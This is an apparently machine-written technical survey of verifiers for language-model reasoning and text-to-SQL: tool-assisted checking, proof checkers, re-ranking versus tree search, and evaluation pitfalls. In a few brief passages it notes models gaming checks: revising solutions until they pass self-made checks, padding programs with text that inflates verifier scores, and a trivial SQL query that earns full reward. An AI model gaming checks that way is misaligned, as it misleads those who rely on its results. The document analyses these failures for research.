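The table gives accuracy in percent with 64 solutions per problem. The MATH results are for a 500-problem sample.

| Benchmark | Small model | Reward model | Majority voting | Reward model alone | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | SmolLM2-360M | critic | 5.8 | 7.0 | 10.8 |
| MATH | Qwen2.5-0.5B | critic | 42.8 | 44.6 | 47.2 |
| MATH | Llama-3.2-1B | critic | 45.8 | 45.4 | 50.6 |
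| MATH | Llama-3.2-1B | process | 45.8 | 47.4 | 53.2 |
| GSM8K | SmolLM2-360M | critic | 28.5 | 31.4 | 39.9 |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-0.5B | critic | 61.7 | 66.0 | 68.3 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.2-1B | critic | 69.5 | 71.9 | 74.6 |

The filter added 2.3 to 8.5 points. With Llama-3.2-1B, the filter alone reached 52.4% on MATH, without the process reward model, and 73.6% on GSM8K, without the critic. Adding the corresponding reward model raised each score by only about a point. Having the critic judge solutions a second time without tools raised its MATH accuracy only from 45.4% to 46.0%, so checking twice does not by itself explain the filter's gain.

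The filter uses much less computation than a critic. The critic generated about 4,400 tokens for each solution, and the checking code took about 600. A process reward model generates no text, so adding the filter to it roughly doubles the total computation. With a small compute budget, using that computation to generate more solutions worked better.

The filter helped most in algebra, number theory, and counting and probability, but it lowered accuracy in geometry and on the hardest of MATH's five difficulty levels. Small models probably can't write correct checks for hard problems, just as they can't write correct solutions. The filter also helped larger critics less, but on MATH a 1-billion-parameter critic with the filter beat an 8-billion-parameter critic without it.

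### Checking the claims in a solution one by one

Larger models make fewer arithmetic mistakes, so checking their solutions requires finding mistakes in the reasoning. Zou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction*, break a solution into claims and test them in order. Their system, AGPV, prompts the same language model to play several roles.

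One role reads the solution and lists its key claims, along with a plan for checking them. The list includes requirements of the problem that the solution may not mention, such as finding all the roots of an equation. Another role goes through the claims in order, judging simple ones directly and requesting a calculation for the rest. A tool-using role turns each request into Python code, which can call SymPy or Z3, a program that determines whether constraints can all hold at once.

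Checking stops at the first claim that fails, because later steps may depend on it. The system summarizes the evidence and redoes the solution from that point. If the final answer changes, it writes a new list of claims; otherwise, it updates the old one. The cycle runs at most three times.

One competition problem asks how many ways the numbers 1 to 7 can go around a circle so that no two neighbors have a product above 20. DeepSeek-V4-Pro first answered 28. Its solution correctly placed 7 between 1 and 2, but wrongly ruled out placing 6 next to 1. The checking program went through the possible orderings, confirmed the placement of 7 and counted 56 valid arrangements. The model then found the arrangements it had missed and corrected its answer.

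Zou and colleagues tested AGPV with four models on 170 problems from recent competitions and from AMO Bench, a set of harder problems. AGPV raised average accuracy from 42.2% to 63.8%. The best alternative, Self-Refine, reached 50.3% by having a model write feedback on its solution in prose and then revise the solution. The 95% confidence interval for AGPV's lead over Self-Refine is 9.9 to 17.4 points.

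All four models ran with their reasoning modes turned off. Reasoning at length before answering can help such models catch some of their own mistakes. They can therefore do better than the initial 42.2%, and AGPV might add less with reasoning turned on.

### Judging compared with correcting

AGPV starts from a single solution, so better judging can raise its accuracy only if the model can also produce a better solution. The reported counts are enough to calculate how well it judged solutions and how well it produced better ones. There were 680 initial solutions, one for each combination of model and problem.

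| Initial solution | Passed the first check | Failed, final answer correct | Failed, final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (287) | 267 | 15 | 5 |
| Wrong (393) | 87 | 152 | 154 |

AGPV rejected 78% of the wrong solutions and 7% of the correct ones. It then fixed almost exactly half of the wrong solutions it had rejected. Correction limited the final accuracy more than judging did. If AGPV had rejected all 393 wrong solutions and still fixed half of them, accuracy would have been about 70%. If it had instead fixed every wrong solution it did reject, accuracy would have been about 86%.

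Passing a check was weaker evidence of correctness after a solution had been revised. Solutions that passed at the first attempt were correct 75.4% of the time, compared with 62.6% for those that failed at first and passed later. This is partly because the second group contains harder problems. A model may also revise its solution until it passes the model's own checks, without making the solution right. Only 18 of the 88 solutions that still failed at the last check were correct, so a system could reasonably decline to answer in those cases.

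Self-Refine corrected 17.3% of the initially wrong answers and made 4.5% of the correct ones wrong, while AGPV corrected 38.7% and made 1.7% wrong. Prose feedback seems worse than AGPV at finding real mistakes and at leaving correct answers alone.

### How much of the gain comes from running code

AGPV does much more than run code, so its lead over Self-Refine can't all be due to execution. To measure how much the tools contribute, Zou and colleagues turned them off. With an updated version of DeepSeek Flash, the full system scored 77.1% and the version without tools 67.1%, a difference of 17 problems. None of the other five changes they tried lowered accuracy as much. Accuracy fell to 71.8% without the list of key claims and to 72.4% without the prompt to look for omissions.

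Turning off the tools also reduced model calls per problem from 19.4 to 6.7 and tokens from about 154,000 to 55,000, so some of the ten points may come from the extra calls and tokens. The test also does not separate the tools' effect on judging solutions from their effect on correcting them, because AGPV uses its tools for both.

Another comparison is with ProgCo, an earlier method in which the model writes a checking program and works through it step by step instead of running it. Zou and colleagues also tested a version, ProgCo-Py, that uses feedback from a real Python interpreter. The table shows accuracy in percent.

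| Model | ProgCo | ProgCo-Py | Python runs per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 58.2 | 62.4 | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.2 | 48.2 | 10.5 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 57.1 | 58.8 | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.9 | 28.2 | 0.006 |
| Average | 45.6 | 49.4 | – |

Real execution appears to add 3.8 points on average, but this figure is uncertain. GPT-5.6 Luna ran Python only about once across all 170 problems and still gained 2.3 points, or four problems, which must come from chance or from differences in the prompts. Qwen did run code but gained less than Luna. Only the two DeepSeek models, with gains of seven and twelve problems, clearly gained more than Luna.

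Running more code did not by itself improve accuracy. With DeepSeek Flash, ProgCo-Py ran ten times as many programs as AGPV and used an estimated 17 million tokens per problem, yet its accuracy was ten points lower. AGPV's requests are probably more informative because each one tests a specific claim.

AGPV also uses many tokens, about 89,000 per problem on DeepSeek Flash, which is roughly 2.5 times as many as Self-Refine. Zou and colleagues also compared the methods at equal token budgets, counting only tokens used after the initial answer. At 40,000 tokens per problem, Self-Refine led by 59.4% to 54.7%. AGPV overtook it at about 61,000 tokens and led by 65.9% to 61.8% at 90,000. At 700,000 tokens, AGPV reached 74.1%, while Self-Refine had barely improved, to 62.4%.

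Writing checks once and reusing them takes less compute than writing new ones for each answer. *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) has a language model write a few Python functions that each test one property of an answer. A search procedure then revises the functions using labeled examples that they classify incorrectly. The final sets contain one to six functions.

GPT-5.4 wrote one set of functions for checking answers to AIME, a competition for strong high-school students. On answers from GPT-4.1, the search raised the set's F1 score, which penalizes both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, from 38.8 to 80.1. Those answers had also guided the search, so the rise from 50.1 to 74.8 on answers from a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, is more informative. The finished functions can check answers without the answer key that the search requires.

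### Comparing an answer with a known one

Tools can also help when the correct answer is already available, because two formulas can look different but have the same value. Checkers based on fixed rules often miss such matches, and language models can get the calculation wrong. *CoSineVerifier* (Feng, An and colleagues, 2025) trains a 4-billion-parameter model to compare answers using a Python interpreter and a unit converter.

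In one physics problem, a model's answer is 8√(5 + 2.5√3)/5 seconds, and the reference answer is √(1604(2 + √3)/505) seconds. CoSineVerifier calculates both values, 4.89 and 3.44, and marks the model's answer wrong. It does not judge the reasoning or try to solve the problem. Because the check needs a reference answer, it is oracle feedback, and its uses are limited to grading and training.

The model learned first from examples of tool use and then through reinforcement learning. A correct verdict scored 1 point, or 1.5 if the model had used a tool, and a wrong verdict without a tool scored −0.5. When the model used a tool, 76.9% of its verdicts were correct before reinforcement learning and 90.0% were correct afterwards.

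On VerifyBench-Hard, a benchmark for this kind of comparison, CoSineVerifier scored 91.9%, compared with 84.1% for the model it started from and 88.7% for OpenAI's o3. A version without tools scored 85.4%. That version was also trained differently and answers in a single word, with no room to reason, so the tools account for an unknown part of the 6.5-point difference.

The model can still make mistakes when it calls a tool. In one example, it had to compare −7.00 kJ/mol with a reference value in different units, and it left out the minus sign when it called the converter. The verdict was still correct because the magnitudes did not match.

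Feng and colleagues also used CoSineVerifier to reward another model during training on competition mathematics. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024 was 1.7 to 6.6 points higher than when it was trained with the other verifiers they tried. Better judging during training led to better solutions, even though no verifier checked the model's answers when it was used.

### Proof checkers

Running a Python program usually tests particular numbers or cases, so an incomplete answer can pass if the program tries too few of them. A proof can cover every case, and AGPV imitates a proof by requiring each claim to follow from the problem and the earlier claims. Zou and colleagues show by induction that the final answer must then be right if the claims cover everything the problem asks and the system judges each claim reliably. In practice, these conditions often fail, and 176 of the 592 solutions that passed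 all their checks (30%) were wrong.

Proof checkers such as Lean replace the model's judgment of each step with a fixed program. A person or a model writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the checker accepts the proof only if every step follows by the rules. Otherwise it reports where the proof failed and often what remains to be shown, and a generator can use this feedback to try again. This process doesn't require an answer key. But a rejection is weak evidence that a solution is wrong, because the idea may be sound even if its formal version has a gap.

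An accepted proof shows that the formal statement is true, but the statement may not express the original problem. For example, the wrong solution to the Tylenol problem becomes `2 * 375 / 6 = 125` in Lean. Lean will accept a proof of this because the arithmetic is correct, even though the right answer to the problem is 3,000.

Definitions can also differ from what a reader expects. In Lean, subtraction on whole numbers from zero upwards never gives a result below zero, so 50 − 99 equals 0. If the prices were defined as such numbers, the wrong calculation for the boots would give 0 instead of −49, without the negative sign that exposed the mistake.

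A verifier that relies on Lean still has to check that the formal statement matches the question, and no formal proof covers this step. Checking the match is often much less work than checking the whole argument, because a reader can leave the proof to Lean and read only the statement and its definitions.

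## What a more accurate verifier does for the final answer

A verifier's accuracy on pairs matters to a user only if it changes the answer the system returns. How often that happens depends on the rest of the batch and how the system uses the scores. Chen and colleagues compared three uses, which they call planning methods: re-ranking a batch, revising the best candidate over several rounds, and building a program step by step with a tree search.

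### From pairs to a whole batch

An idealised calculation shows how pairwise accuracy relates to picking the right candidate. Suppose a batch contains one correct and four wrong candidates. Their scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, and the correct candidate's average score is d standard deviations higher than the others'. Then

pairwise accuracy = Φ(d/√2)

P(correct candidate scores highest) = ∫ φ(x − d) Φ(x)⁴ dx

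Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution, and Φ(x) is the probability of a value below x.

| Pairwise accuracy | Correct candidate scores highest |
|---|---|
| 50% | 20% |
| 80% | 56% |
| 90% | 74% |

So a verifier that judges nine pairs in ten correctly still picks a wrong candidate about a quarter of the time. (Multiplying 0.9 by itself four times gives 66%, which is too low. All four comparisons involve the same correct candidate, and if it happens to get a high score, it tends to win all of them.)

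The calculation also assumes that the batch contains a correct candidate. In Chen and colleagues' BIRD sample, about 27% of batches did. If each of those batches had exactly one correct candidate, raising pairwise accuracy from 80% to 90% would add only about five percentage points to final accuracy.

### Three ways of using the scores

Re-ranking uses the verifier once, to pick the best of five complete candidates.

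Iterative correction starts in the same way, but then asks the generator to revise the best candidate. The verifier scores the revisions, and the best one goes into the next round. This continues for up to ten rounds. It stops early if a score exceeds 0.99 or if three rounds in a row bring no improvement. In the example that Chen and colleagues give of their SQL revision prompt, the generator receives the schema, the question and the old query, labelled as buggy. The prompt contains no error message, so the generator has to guess what is wrong. (The "buggy" query in the example is in fact correct.)

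Tree search builds a program one step at a time, where a step is an SQL clause or a line of Python. It keeps a list of partial programs with their scores and repeats five operations:

1. Take the partial program with the highest score.
2. Have the generator propose several next steps.
3. Have the generator complete the program from each proposed step.
4. Score the completed programs with the verifier, and give each step the score of its best completion.
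5. Add the extended partial programs to the list, and stop if one of them is complete.

This is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, a family of methods that evaluate an unfinished plan by trying ways to finish it. Scoring the partial programs directly would be much faster, but language models did this poorly in a preliminary test.

A wrong score does more damage in the two longer methods, iterative correction and tree search, than in re-ranking, where it can lead to one bad choice. In iterative correction, it can also make the system revise the wrong candidate or stop too soon. In tree search, it can commit the system to a bad first clause.

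### What the observations added

The table shows final accuracy in percent before and after Chen and colleagues gave the verifier both the executability check and the execution result. CodeLlama-13B generated all the candidates.

| Benchmark | Verifier | Re-ranking | Iterative correction | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | CodeLlama-13B | 57.5 → 65.5 | 51.7 → 62.0 | 55.5 → 62.5 |
| Spider | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 58.3 → 67.0 | 52.7 → 67.5 | 56.2 → 66.0 |
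| Spider | CodeLlama-13B, fine-tuned | 61.5 → 70.3 | 51.7 → 68.0 | 56.0 → 67.5 |
| BIRD | CodeLlama-13B | 13.3 → 21.0 | 13.3 → 24.3 | 13.3 → 22.7 |
| BIRD | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 18.0 → 22.3 | 17.3 → 25.0 | 14.0 → 22.7 |
| BIRD | CodeLlama-13B, fine-tuned | 14.3 → 23.7 | 13.0 → 26.3 | 13.0 → 21.7 |
| GSM8K | CodeLlama-13B | 39.7 → 42.8 | 10.2 → 42.2 | 41.0 → 46.0 |
| GSM8K | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 47.0 → 47.6 | 37.0 → 48.4 | 50.0 → 51.0 |

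Tree search was so slow that its GSM8K figures cover only 100 of the 500 problems.

The simplest alternative to these systems is to have the generator write one query, picking the most probable token at each step, which scored 62.3% on Spider. None of the systems beat that score without the observations, but re-ranking beat it with every verifier once the observations were included.

The three verifiers share the same executability check, so differences between them come from how well they judge the queries that pass. The fine-tuned verifier beat the original CodeLlama-13B by 4.8 points on Spider and 2.7 on BIRD, so accuracy depended on more than discarding queries that failed to execute. However, Chen and colleagues did not run the full systems with the check alone, so it is unknown how much the check and the execution results each contributed to final accuracy.

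With oracle feedback instead of a real verifier, re-ranking reached 71.0% on Spider, 27.0% on BIRD and 64.1% on GSM8K. These figures are roughly the ceilings for choosing among five candidates. With the fine-tuned verifier, adding the observations closed about 93% of the gap to the ceiling on Spider and 74% on BIRD. With GPT-3.5-Turbo on GSM8K, adding them closed only 4%.

Re-ranking on Spider therefore had almost no room left to improve, and a better verifier could have helped only by guiding the system to new candidates. On GSM8K, re-ranking had plenty of room to improve, but it solved only three more problems out of 500 when GPT-3.5-Turbo's pairwise accuracy rose by 4.4 points. A true gain of two or three points could easily go undetected in a sample of this size. A stronger verifier would have helped much more. Without any observations, GPT-4-Turbo ranked a correct program first for 59.8%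 of the GSM8K problems, so re-ranking with it should have reached about that accuracy.

### How correction lowered accuracy to 10.2%

The most extreme result in the table comes from iterative correction on GSM8K with CodeLlama-13B as both generator and verifier. This setup solved 10.2% of the problems, while the same generator solved 39.4% when it wrote a single program.

When instructed to write a corrected program, the generator often copied the old one and added explanations and correction steps in English. These sentences shared words with the problem, which raised the verifier's score, but they also stopped the program from running. The system then selected these broken programs over the working one it had started with.

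GPT-3.5-Turbo made the same mistake less often. It sometimes gave the first program a score above 0.99, which ended the process before the generator could add any English, so accuracy fell only to 37.0%.

The executability check solved most of the problem by scoring the broken programs zero. Accuracy recovered to 42.2% with CodeLlama-13B and 48.4% with GPT-3.5-Turbo. The check had raised CodeLlama-13B's pairwise accuracy on GSM8K by only 2.3 points, because programs that fail to run were rare in the original batches. Revision made them common, so the check helped far more during correction than it had on fixed pairs.

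### The simulated verifier and the 90% claim

Chen and colleagues simulated verifiers of different quality to find out how accurate a verifier needs to be. Each one computes the true score s using the correct answer, then returns s with probability τ and 1 − s otherwise, so a verifier with τ = 1.0 is perfect.

Re-ranking improved steadily as τ rose. On SQL, every method needed a τ of about 0.8 to beat a single query. Tree search did worse than the other two methods up to 0.8, then improved sharply at 0.9 and overtook them. Chen and colleagues conclude that iterative correction and tree search need a verifier with at least 90% accuracy to improve much on re-ranking.

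In their own experiments, iterative correction was usually indistinguishable from re-ranking until the verifier was perfect, so 90% accuracy was not enough for this method. Even with a perfect verifier, the longer methods were not always clearly better.

| Perfect verifier | Re-ranking | Iterative correction | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 71.0 | 76.0 | 76.2 |
| BIRD | 27.0 | 32.7 | 29.3 |
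| GSM8K | 64.1 | 66.0 | 73.0 |

Both gains on Spider and the gain from iterative correction on BIRD were statistically significant. The other three were not, including tree search's apparently large lead on GSM8K, which was measured on only 100 problems.

Tree search did worse than iterative correction on BIRD, partly because a perfect verifier gives no guidance until the search finds something partly right. At the start, every completion may score zero, and the search has to choose among first clauses with the same score. Such ties explain 12 of the 25 questions that iterative correction answered correctly and tree search did not. Tree search correctly answered 15 others that iterative correction missed, so the difference could be chance (p = 0.15).

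### Random errors and repeated errors

The simulation is a reasonable model of an imperfect verifier when the system chooses once from a fixed batch. A correct candidate has a true score of 1 and a wrong one has a true score of 0. When comparing the two, the verifier reports both scores correctly with probability τ² and flips exactly one with probability 2τ(1 − τ), which produces a tie. If ties are broken at random, pairwise accuracy is τ² + τ(1 − τ) = τ. With one correct candidate among five, the system picks it 55% of the time at τ = 0.8 and 75% at τ = 0.9. The calculation with normal distributions gives almost the same figures.

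The resemblance ends once a system generates new candidates. The simulated verifier draws a new random number for every evaluation, so each wrong program has an independent chance of looking right. At τ = 0.9, the chance that at least one wrong program has its score flipped is 41% after five evaluations and 88% after twenty. Tree search is especially vulnerable because it gives each step the score of its best completion, so one flipped score can promote a whole branch. This probably explains why simulated tree search did so badly at τ = 0.8.

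A language model's errors are not independent in this way. It will usually give the same query the same score, so evaluating that query again does not create a new error. But if it overrates one query that counts rows instead of distinct values, it will probably overrate others that do the same. The longer methods build on whatever scores well, so they are likely to end up with these overrated programs, as happened with the English explanations on GSM8K.

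Real errors could therefore do less damage than simulated ones in some searches and more in others. There is no reason to expect the threshold to be 90% for both.

With the observations, GPT-3.5-Turbo reached 90.0% pairwise accuracy as a verifier on Spider. Yet iterative correction beat re-ranking by only half a point, and tree search did a point worse. A perfect verifier had gained five points from each method on the same benchmark, so there was room for improvement.

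One likely reason is that the executability check alone decided roughly half of the pairs. By the same calculation as for BIRD earlier, GPT-3.5-Turbo was right on only about 80% of the remaining Spider pairs. As a search discards failing queries, it increasingly has to choose among queries that run. At 80% accuracy, simulated tree search still did worse than re-ranking. A more useful threshold would be the verifier's accuracy on the candidates the search produces, which can't be measured on a fixed set of pairs.

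### Answers lost and gained

The longer methods changed many answers, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Chen and colleagues counted the questions that re-ranking answered correctly and another method did not. These counts and the overall accuracies together give the number of questions that only the other method answered correctly. The verifiers, both given observations, were the fine-tuned CodeLlama-13B for SQL and GPT-3.5-Turbo for GSM8K.

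| Benchmark | Method | Lost | Gained | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider (400) | Iterative correction | 37 | 28 | −9 |
| Spider (400) | Tree search | 28 | 17 | −11 |
| BIRD (300) | Iterative correction | 17 | 25 | +8 |
| BIRD (300) | Tree search | 24 | 18 | −6 |
| GSM8K (500) | Iterative correction | 48 | 52 | +4 |

None of these net changes is statistically significant. Iterative correction beat re-ranking on BIRD with all three verifiers, by 2.6 to 3.3 points, so it may have had a real advantage there that 300 questions were too few to confirm.

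Chen and colleagues sorted the losses into discrimination errors, where the verifier scored a wrong program above a correct one, and exploration errors, where the method stopped before finding a correct program. Discrimination errors made up at least half of the losses for every method and benchmark, including 29 of the 37 losses from iterative correction on Spider.

In 15 of those 29 cases, iterative correction found a correct query but then replaced it with a wrong one that scored higher. If it had kept the correct query in all 15, its accuracy on Spider would have been about 71.8% instead of 68.0%, slightly above re-ranking. The difference also shows how much a system can gain by using the answer key to decide when to stop.

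Exploration errors are easier to reduce, since a system can sample more steps or run for more rounds. But this takes more time and produces more wrong programs that the verifier might score too highly.

### Time

On BIRD, re-ranking took 16 to 24 seconds per question, iterative correction took 41 to 85, and tree search took 263 to 405. Tree search was about 15 to 23 times slower than re-ranking and 3 to 10 times slower than iterative correction. It spent most of its time completing partial programs to score them.

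The observations made tree search faster (from 405 to 263 seconds with GPT-3.5-Turbo), probably because the check quickly eliminated branches that could not run. They made iterative correction slower with two of the three verifiers. A more accurate verifier is less likely to give a wrong program a very high score, which would end the process. In the Spider simulation, the average number of rounds rose from 1.3 at τ = 0.6 to 1.7 with a perfect verifier.

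All three methods sampled five candidates at a time, but in the time that tree search needed for one question, re-ranking could have sampled and scored about 80. Chen and colleagues did not test re-ranking with that many candidates. It might not have helped much, since the trained verifier of Tritto and colleagues gained only 0.4 points on BIRD when the number of candidates rose from 8 to 32. But without such a comparison, a gain from tree search may come simply from using more computation.

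### Later systems that search

Papers on three systems from 2025 and 2026 report better results from searching with execution feedback. For each system, the table gives the comparison that is most informative about the resources used. All accuracies are on BIRD, but the Alpha-SQL row covers only a subset of 147 questions.

| System | Compared with | Accuracy (%) | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
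| MCTS-SQL, 1.5 billion parameters | One query | 14.7 → 40.7 | 197 → 2,274 |
| Alpha-SQL, 32 billion | One query | 49.0 → 58.5 | 282 → 111,778 |
| ReEx-SQL, 7 billion | Vote among 8 candidates | 64.1 → 65.3 | 2,850 → 2,563 |

Only the last comparison is at about equal cost, and it shows by far the smallest gain.

*MCTS-SQL* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses search mainly to correct queries iteratively. The system writes one complete query and searches only if the query fails or a language model flags a problem with it. Each node of the search tree is a complete query. The model critiques the query using any error message, revises it, and scores the revision from −95 to 95.

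For the smallest model, accuracy nearly tripled. But the search used as many tokens as 11 or 12 single queries, and Yuan and colleagues did not test re-ranking or voting. Much of the gain probably came from repairing queries that didn't run or used the wrong columns, because those errors became much rarer, while misunderstandings of the question remained. Raising the limit on search steps from five to seven did not improve accuracy.

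The gain also seems to shrink with larger models. With a 7-billion-parameter model, MCTS-SQL reached 53.6%. In *ReEx-SQL*, Dai, Xie and colleagues (2026) got 48.7% from the same model with a single query, although they used a different prompt.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Alpha-SQL*, search over steps of reasoning, such as rephrasing the question, selecting tables, writing the query and revising it after a failed run. There is no verifier that judges whether a query answers the question. When a path through the tree ends in a query, the system samples five more and rewards the path according to how many return the same result:

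R = (1/5) Σ 1[result of y = result of yᵢ]

y is the query at the end of the path, and yᵢ is one of the five samples. After 24 passes through the tree, the system returns the query whose result agrees best with the others. Alpha-SQL uses majority voting both to guide the search and to choose the answer, so a misreading that the generator repeats will receive a high reward.

Alpha-SQL reached 69.7% on BIRD's full development set with a 32-billion-parameter model. Li and colleagues compared it with single queries and other published systems, but their main experiments did not compare it with a vote among independent samples using the same amount of compute.

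*ExpeSQL* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with Alpha-SQL, measured Alpha-SQL's running time and token use. Alpha-SQL took 27 minutes per question on four consumer graphics cards and generated about 400 times as many tokens as generating a single query. The paper's own system samples queries in parallel, votes, and starts again with a diagnosis if a language model rejects the winner. It scored 63.5% on the full development set, against 64.4% for Alpha-SQL, and generated 87% fewer tokens in the efficiency test.

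The 64.4% is lower than the original 69.7% because Yang and colleagues included queries with empty results in the vote. Alpha-SQL normally excludes them, which helps on a benchmark where few correct answers are empty.

Yang and colleagues also found that many branches of Alpha-SQL's tree share the same reasoning and so produce redundant queries. *CA-SQL* (2026) gives a similar explanation for why tree search does poorly on hard questions. If the branches differ too little, a system generates many candidates but only a few different answers.

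Search may be more useful for questions that need several kinds of reasoning. *IESR* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) combines an agreement reward like Alpha-SQL's with separate steps for formulas and units. It reports strong results on SQL questions that involve physics or arithmetic, but weaker results on BIRD and Spider.

### Branching at equal cost

ReEx-SQL provides the best test of whether a tree is worth using. Dai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to run trial queries while it reasons and to read the results before writing its final query. To get several candidates, the system can either start from scratch each time or build a tree by branching from shared reasoning and dropping branches that raise errors. Both methods end with a vote on the results.

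With 16 candidates, independent sampling reached 64.5% on BIRD and used 5,696 tokens per question, while the tree reached 65.3% with 2,563 tokens. Independent sampling with eight candidates used slightly more tokens than the tree and reached 64.1%. At a similar token count, branching therefore gained 1.2 points, or 19 of 1,534 questions. Most of the benefit comes from generating shared reasoning only once.

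Accuracy rose more when the model read query results during its reasoning. Its first trial query was correct for 60.0% of questions and its final query for 63.4%, without any voting. Dai and colleagues report that the model corrected 57 wrong queries and made no correct ones wrong, whereas an older system, DIN-SQL with GPT-3.5, corrected 61 and made 113 wrong. However, the rise in accuracy amounts to only 52 questions, so the model may have made a few correct queries wrong. Its accuracy was 2.5 points higher than that of a model trained in the same way but without running queries.

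*Beam Search, Self-Consistency, and the Limits of Inference-Time Scaling* (Chermsirivatana and MacCormick, 2026) compared beam search with voting at matched budgets on Spider. Beam search extends several partial queries at once and keeps those to which the generator assigns the highest probability, so it needs no verifier. Beam search was significantly more accurate than voting in 11 of 16 comparisons and significantly less accurate in none. With a budget of eight and a 1.5-billion-parameter model, its accuracy was 50.5%, compared with 45.0% for voting.

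This result may not carry over to current systems, because all the models were small and a grammar restricted what they could write. The grammar left out some valid SQL, which hurt the largest model. That model scored 65.4% with beam search under the grammar and 64.3% with a single unrestricted query. Chermsirivatana and MacCormick also found that tests on parts of the development set tended to favour voting, and that this reversed only when they used all 1,034 questions. Comparisons on 147, 300 or 400 questions, including several in this section, could mislead in the same way.

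### Correcting only after a failure

The evidence for iterative correction has improved the most since 2024. *Are These Modules Worth Their Cost?* (Lin, Liu et al., 2026) tested several methods on BIRD's full development set with the same four models. The simplest correction method runs a single query and has the model rewrite it only if it fails or returns nothing. A more elaborate one has the model correct the query using execution feedback, check the correction and revise it again if necessary. For re-ranking, the model scores five candidate queries together with their execution outcomes.

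The table gives accuracy in percent, with the total cost of answering all 1,534 questions in brackets.

| Model | One query | Rewrite after failure | Repeated correction | Vote among five | Re-rank five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.7 ($0.39) | 54.6 ($0.47) | 53.3 ($1.37) | 51.1 ($1.97) | 50.5 ($2.63) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56.3 ($0.55) | 58.2 ($0.62) | 60.0 ($1.88) | 57.3 ($2.76) | 59.0 ($3.60) |
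| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 59.8 ($1.04) | 62.3 ($1.10) | 63.0 ($4.28) | 60.9 ($5.22) | 61.6 ($8.05) |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.3 ($7.31) | 63.3 ($7.91) | 64.0 ($28.58) | 62.7 ($35.86) | 63.8 ($53.35) |

Rewriting after a failure cost 14% to 18% as much as re-ranking, and was more accurate for two of the four models and less accurate for the other two. Repeated correction cost about half as much as re-ranking and was more accurate for all four models, though its lead with GPT-5.4 was only about three questions. Lin and colleagues did not test whether the differences between correction and re-ranking were statistically significant.

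These results are consistent with the 2024 finding that correction needs a very accurate verifier. A query that triggers an error message is almost always wrong. A system that rewrites only after a failure or an empty result leaves most correct queries alone, whereas iterative correction lost 15 correct answers on Spider by rewriting them. The generator also receives information about what went wrong, which the 2024 revision prompt did not include. This form of correction cannot fix a query that runs and returns rows but answers the wrong question.

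## When a successful run misleads the verifier

Running a query shows what it returns on the rows in the current database, but whether it answers the question also depends on what it would return on other rows. A wrong query can therefore return the right table. The result can also look like a failure when the query is correct.

### Agreement by coincidence

Suppose the swimmer table from the earlier example has only three rows.

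| name | nationality |
|---|---|
| Anna | Poland |
| Ben | Kenya |
| Chloe | France |

The question is how many different countries the swimmers are from. `COUNT(DISTINCT nationality)` and `COUNT(nationality)` both return 3 because no two swimmers in the table share a nationality. Majority voting therefore puts the two queries in the same group, and a benchmark that compares results marks both as correct. If a second Kenyan joins, the first query still returns 3, but the second returns 4. The second query was already wrong, even though its result on the original data was right. LEVER struggled when a wrong result had the same type and range as the right one. Here the two results are identical, so a verifier can detect the mistake only from the query text.

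Jin and Zhu describe a less obvious case from BIRD. The question asks which driver had the slowest third lap at the French Grand Prix, and the reference query sorts lap times that the database stores as text. The database compares text one character at a time, so it puts "11:00.365" before "2:05.000". The query still returned the right answer on the original data, presumably because every lap took less than ten minutes. Jin and Zhu exposed the mistake by adding a fictitious driver who took eleven minutes. They changed the data in this way for six of the 48 questions they corrected.

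### When an empty table is the right answer

Suppose someone asks which of the three swimmers are from Iceland. The correct condition, `nationality = 'Iceland'`, returns no rows, while the incorrect condition `nationality LIKE '%land'` returns Anna, who is from Poland. A rule that favors non-empty results would select the incorrect query. EvoSQL would very likely do the same, because it gives every empty result a score of 0.

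Benchmarks rarely penalize this mistake because their makers tend to avoid questions whose correct answer is empty. In *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, Zhu and Choi (2026) corrected about 2,500 questions from BIRD's training set and rewrote any that had an empty answer. They wanted the data for reinforcement learning, in which a model earns a reward when its result matches the reference result, and `SELECT 1 WHERE False` earns the full reward on any question with an empty answer. This is a good reason to rewrite those questions, but it means that a model trained on the corrected data never sees a question whose correct answer is empty.

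### Running queries on many databases

An obvious remedy for coincidences is to compare the queries on more data. Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, generate databases that are likely to separate the reference query from similar but wrong ones. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Make variants of the reference query that each differ from it in one respect, such as a changed number, `>` instead of `>=`, or a missing piece. There are 94 variants per query on average.
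2. Fill the tables with random values, and mix in the constants from the reference query and values close to them. If the query looks for people aged 34 or over, some people in the table will be 34 or 35.
3. Keep the database if it separates the reference query from a variant that none of the databases kept so far could separate.
4. Repeat with up to 1,000 random databases.

This leaves an average of 42 databases per question, which together form a test suite S. A candidate q counts as correct if it gives the same result as the reference query g on all of them:

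correct(q) = 1 if q(w) = g(w) for every database w in S, and 0 otherwise

In the swimmer example, one variant of the reference query lacks `DISTINCT`. To distinguish this variant from the reference, the test suite needs a database in which two swimmers share a nationality. On that database, `COUNT(nationality)` returns the wrong count.

Zhong and colleagues applied their suites to 21 systems that had competed on Spider. Checking results on the original database alone overstated accuracy by an average of 6.5 points, with the gap rising from 3.6 points on easy questions to 11.0 on the hardest. The systems' accuracies ranged from about 40% to 70%, so roughly one in ten of the queries that passed on the original database was wrong. But the ranking of the systems hardly changed. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.98 over all questions and 0.82 on the hardest ones.

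The suites seem to accept few wrong queries. Zhong and colleagues examined 100 queries that passed their test suites but failed Spider's official comparison, which checks the text of the clauses. All 100 were equivalent to their reference queries.

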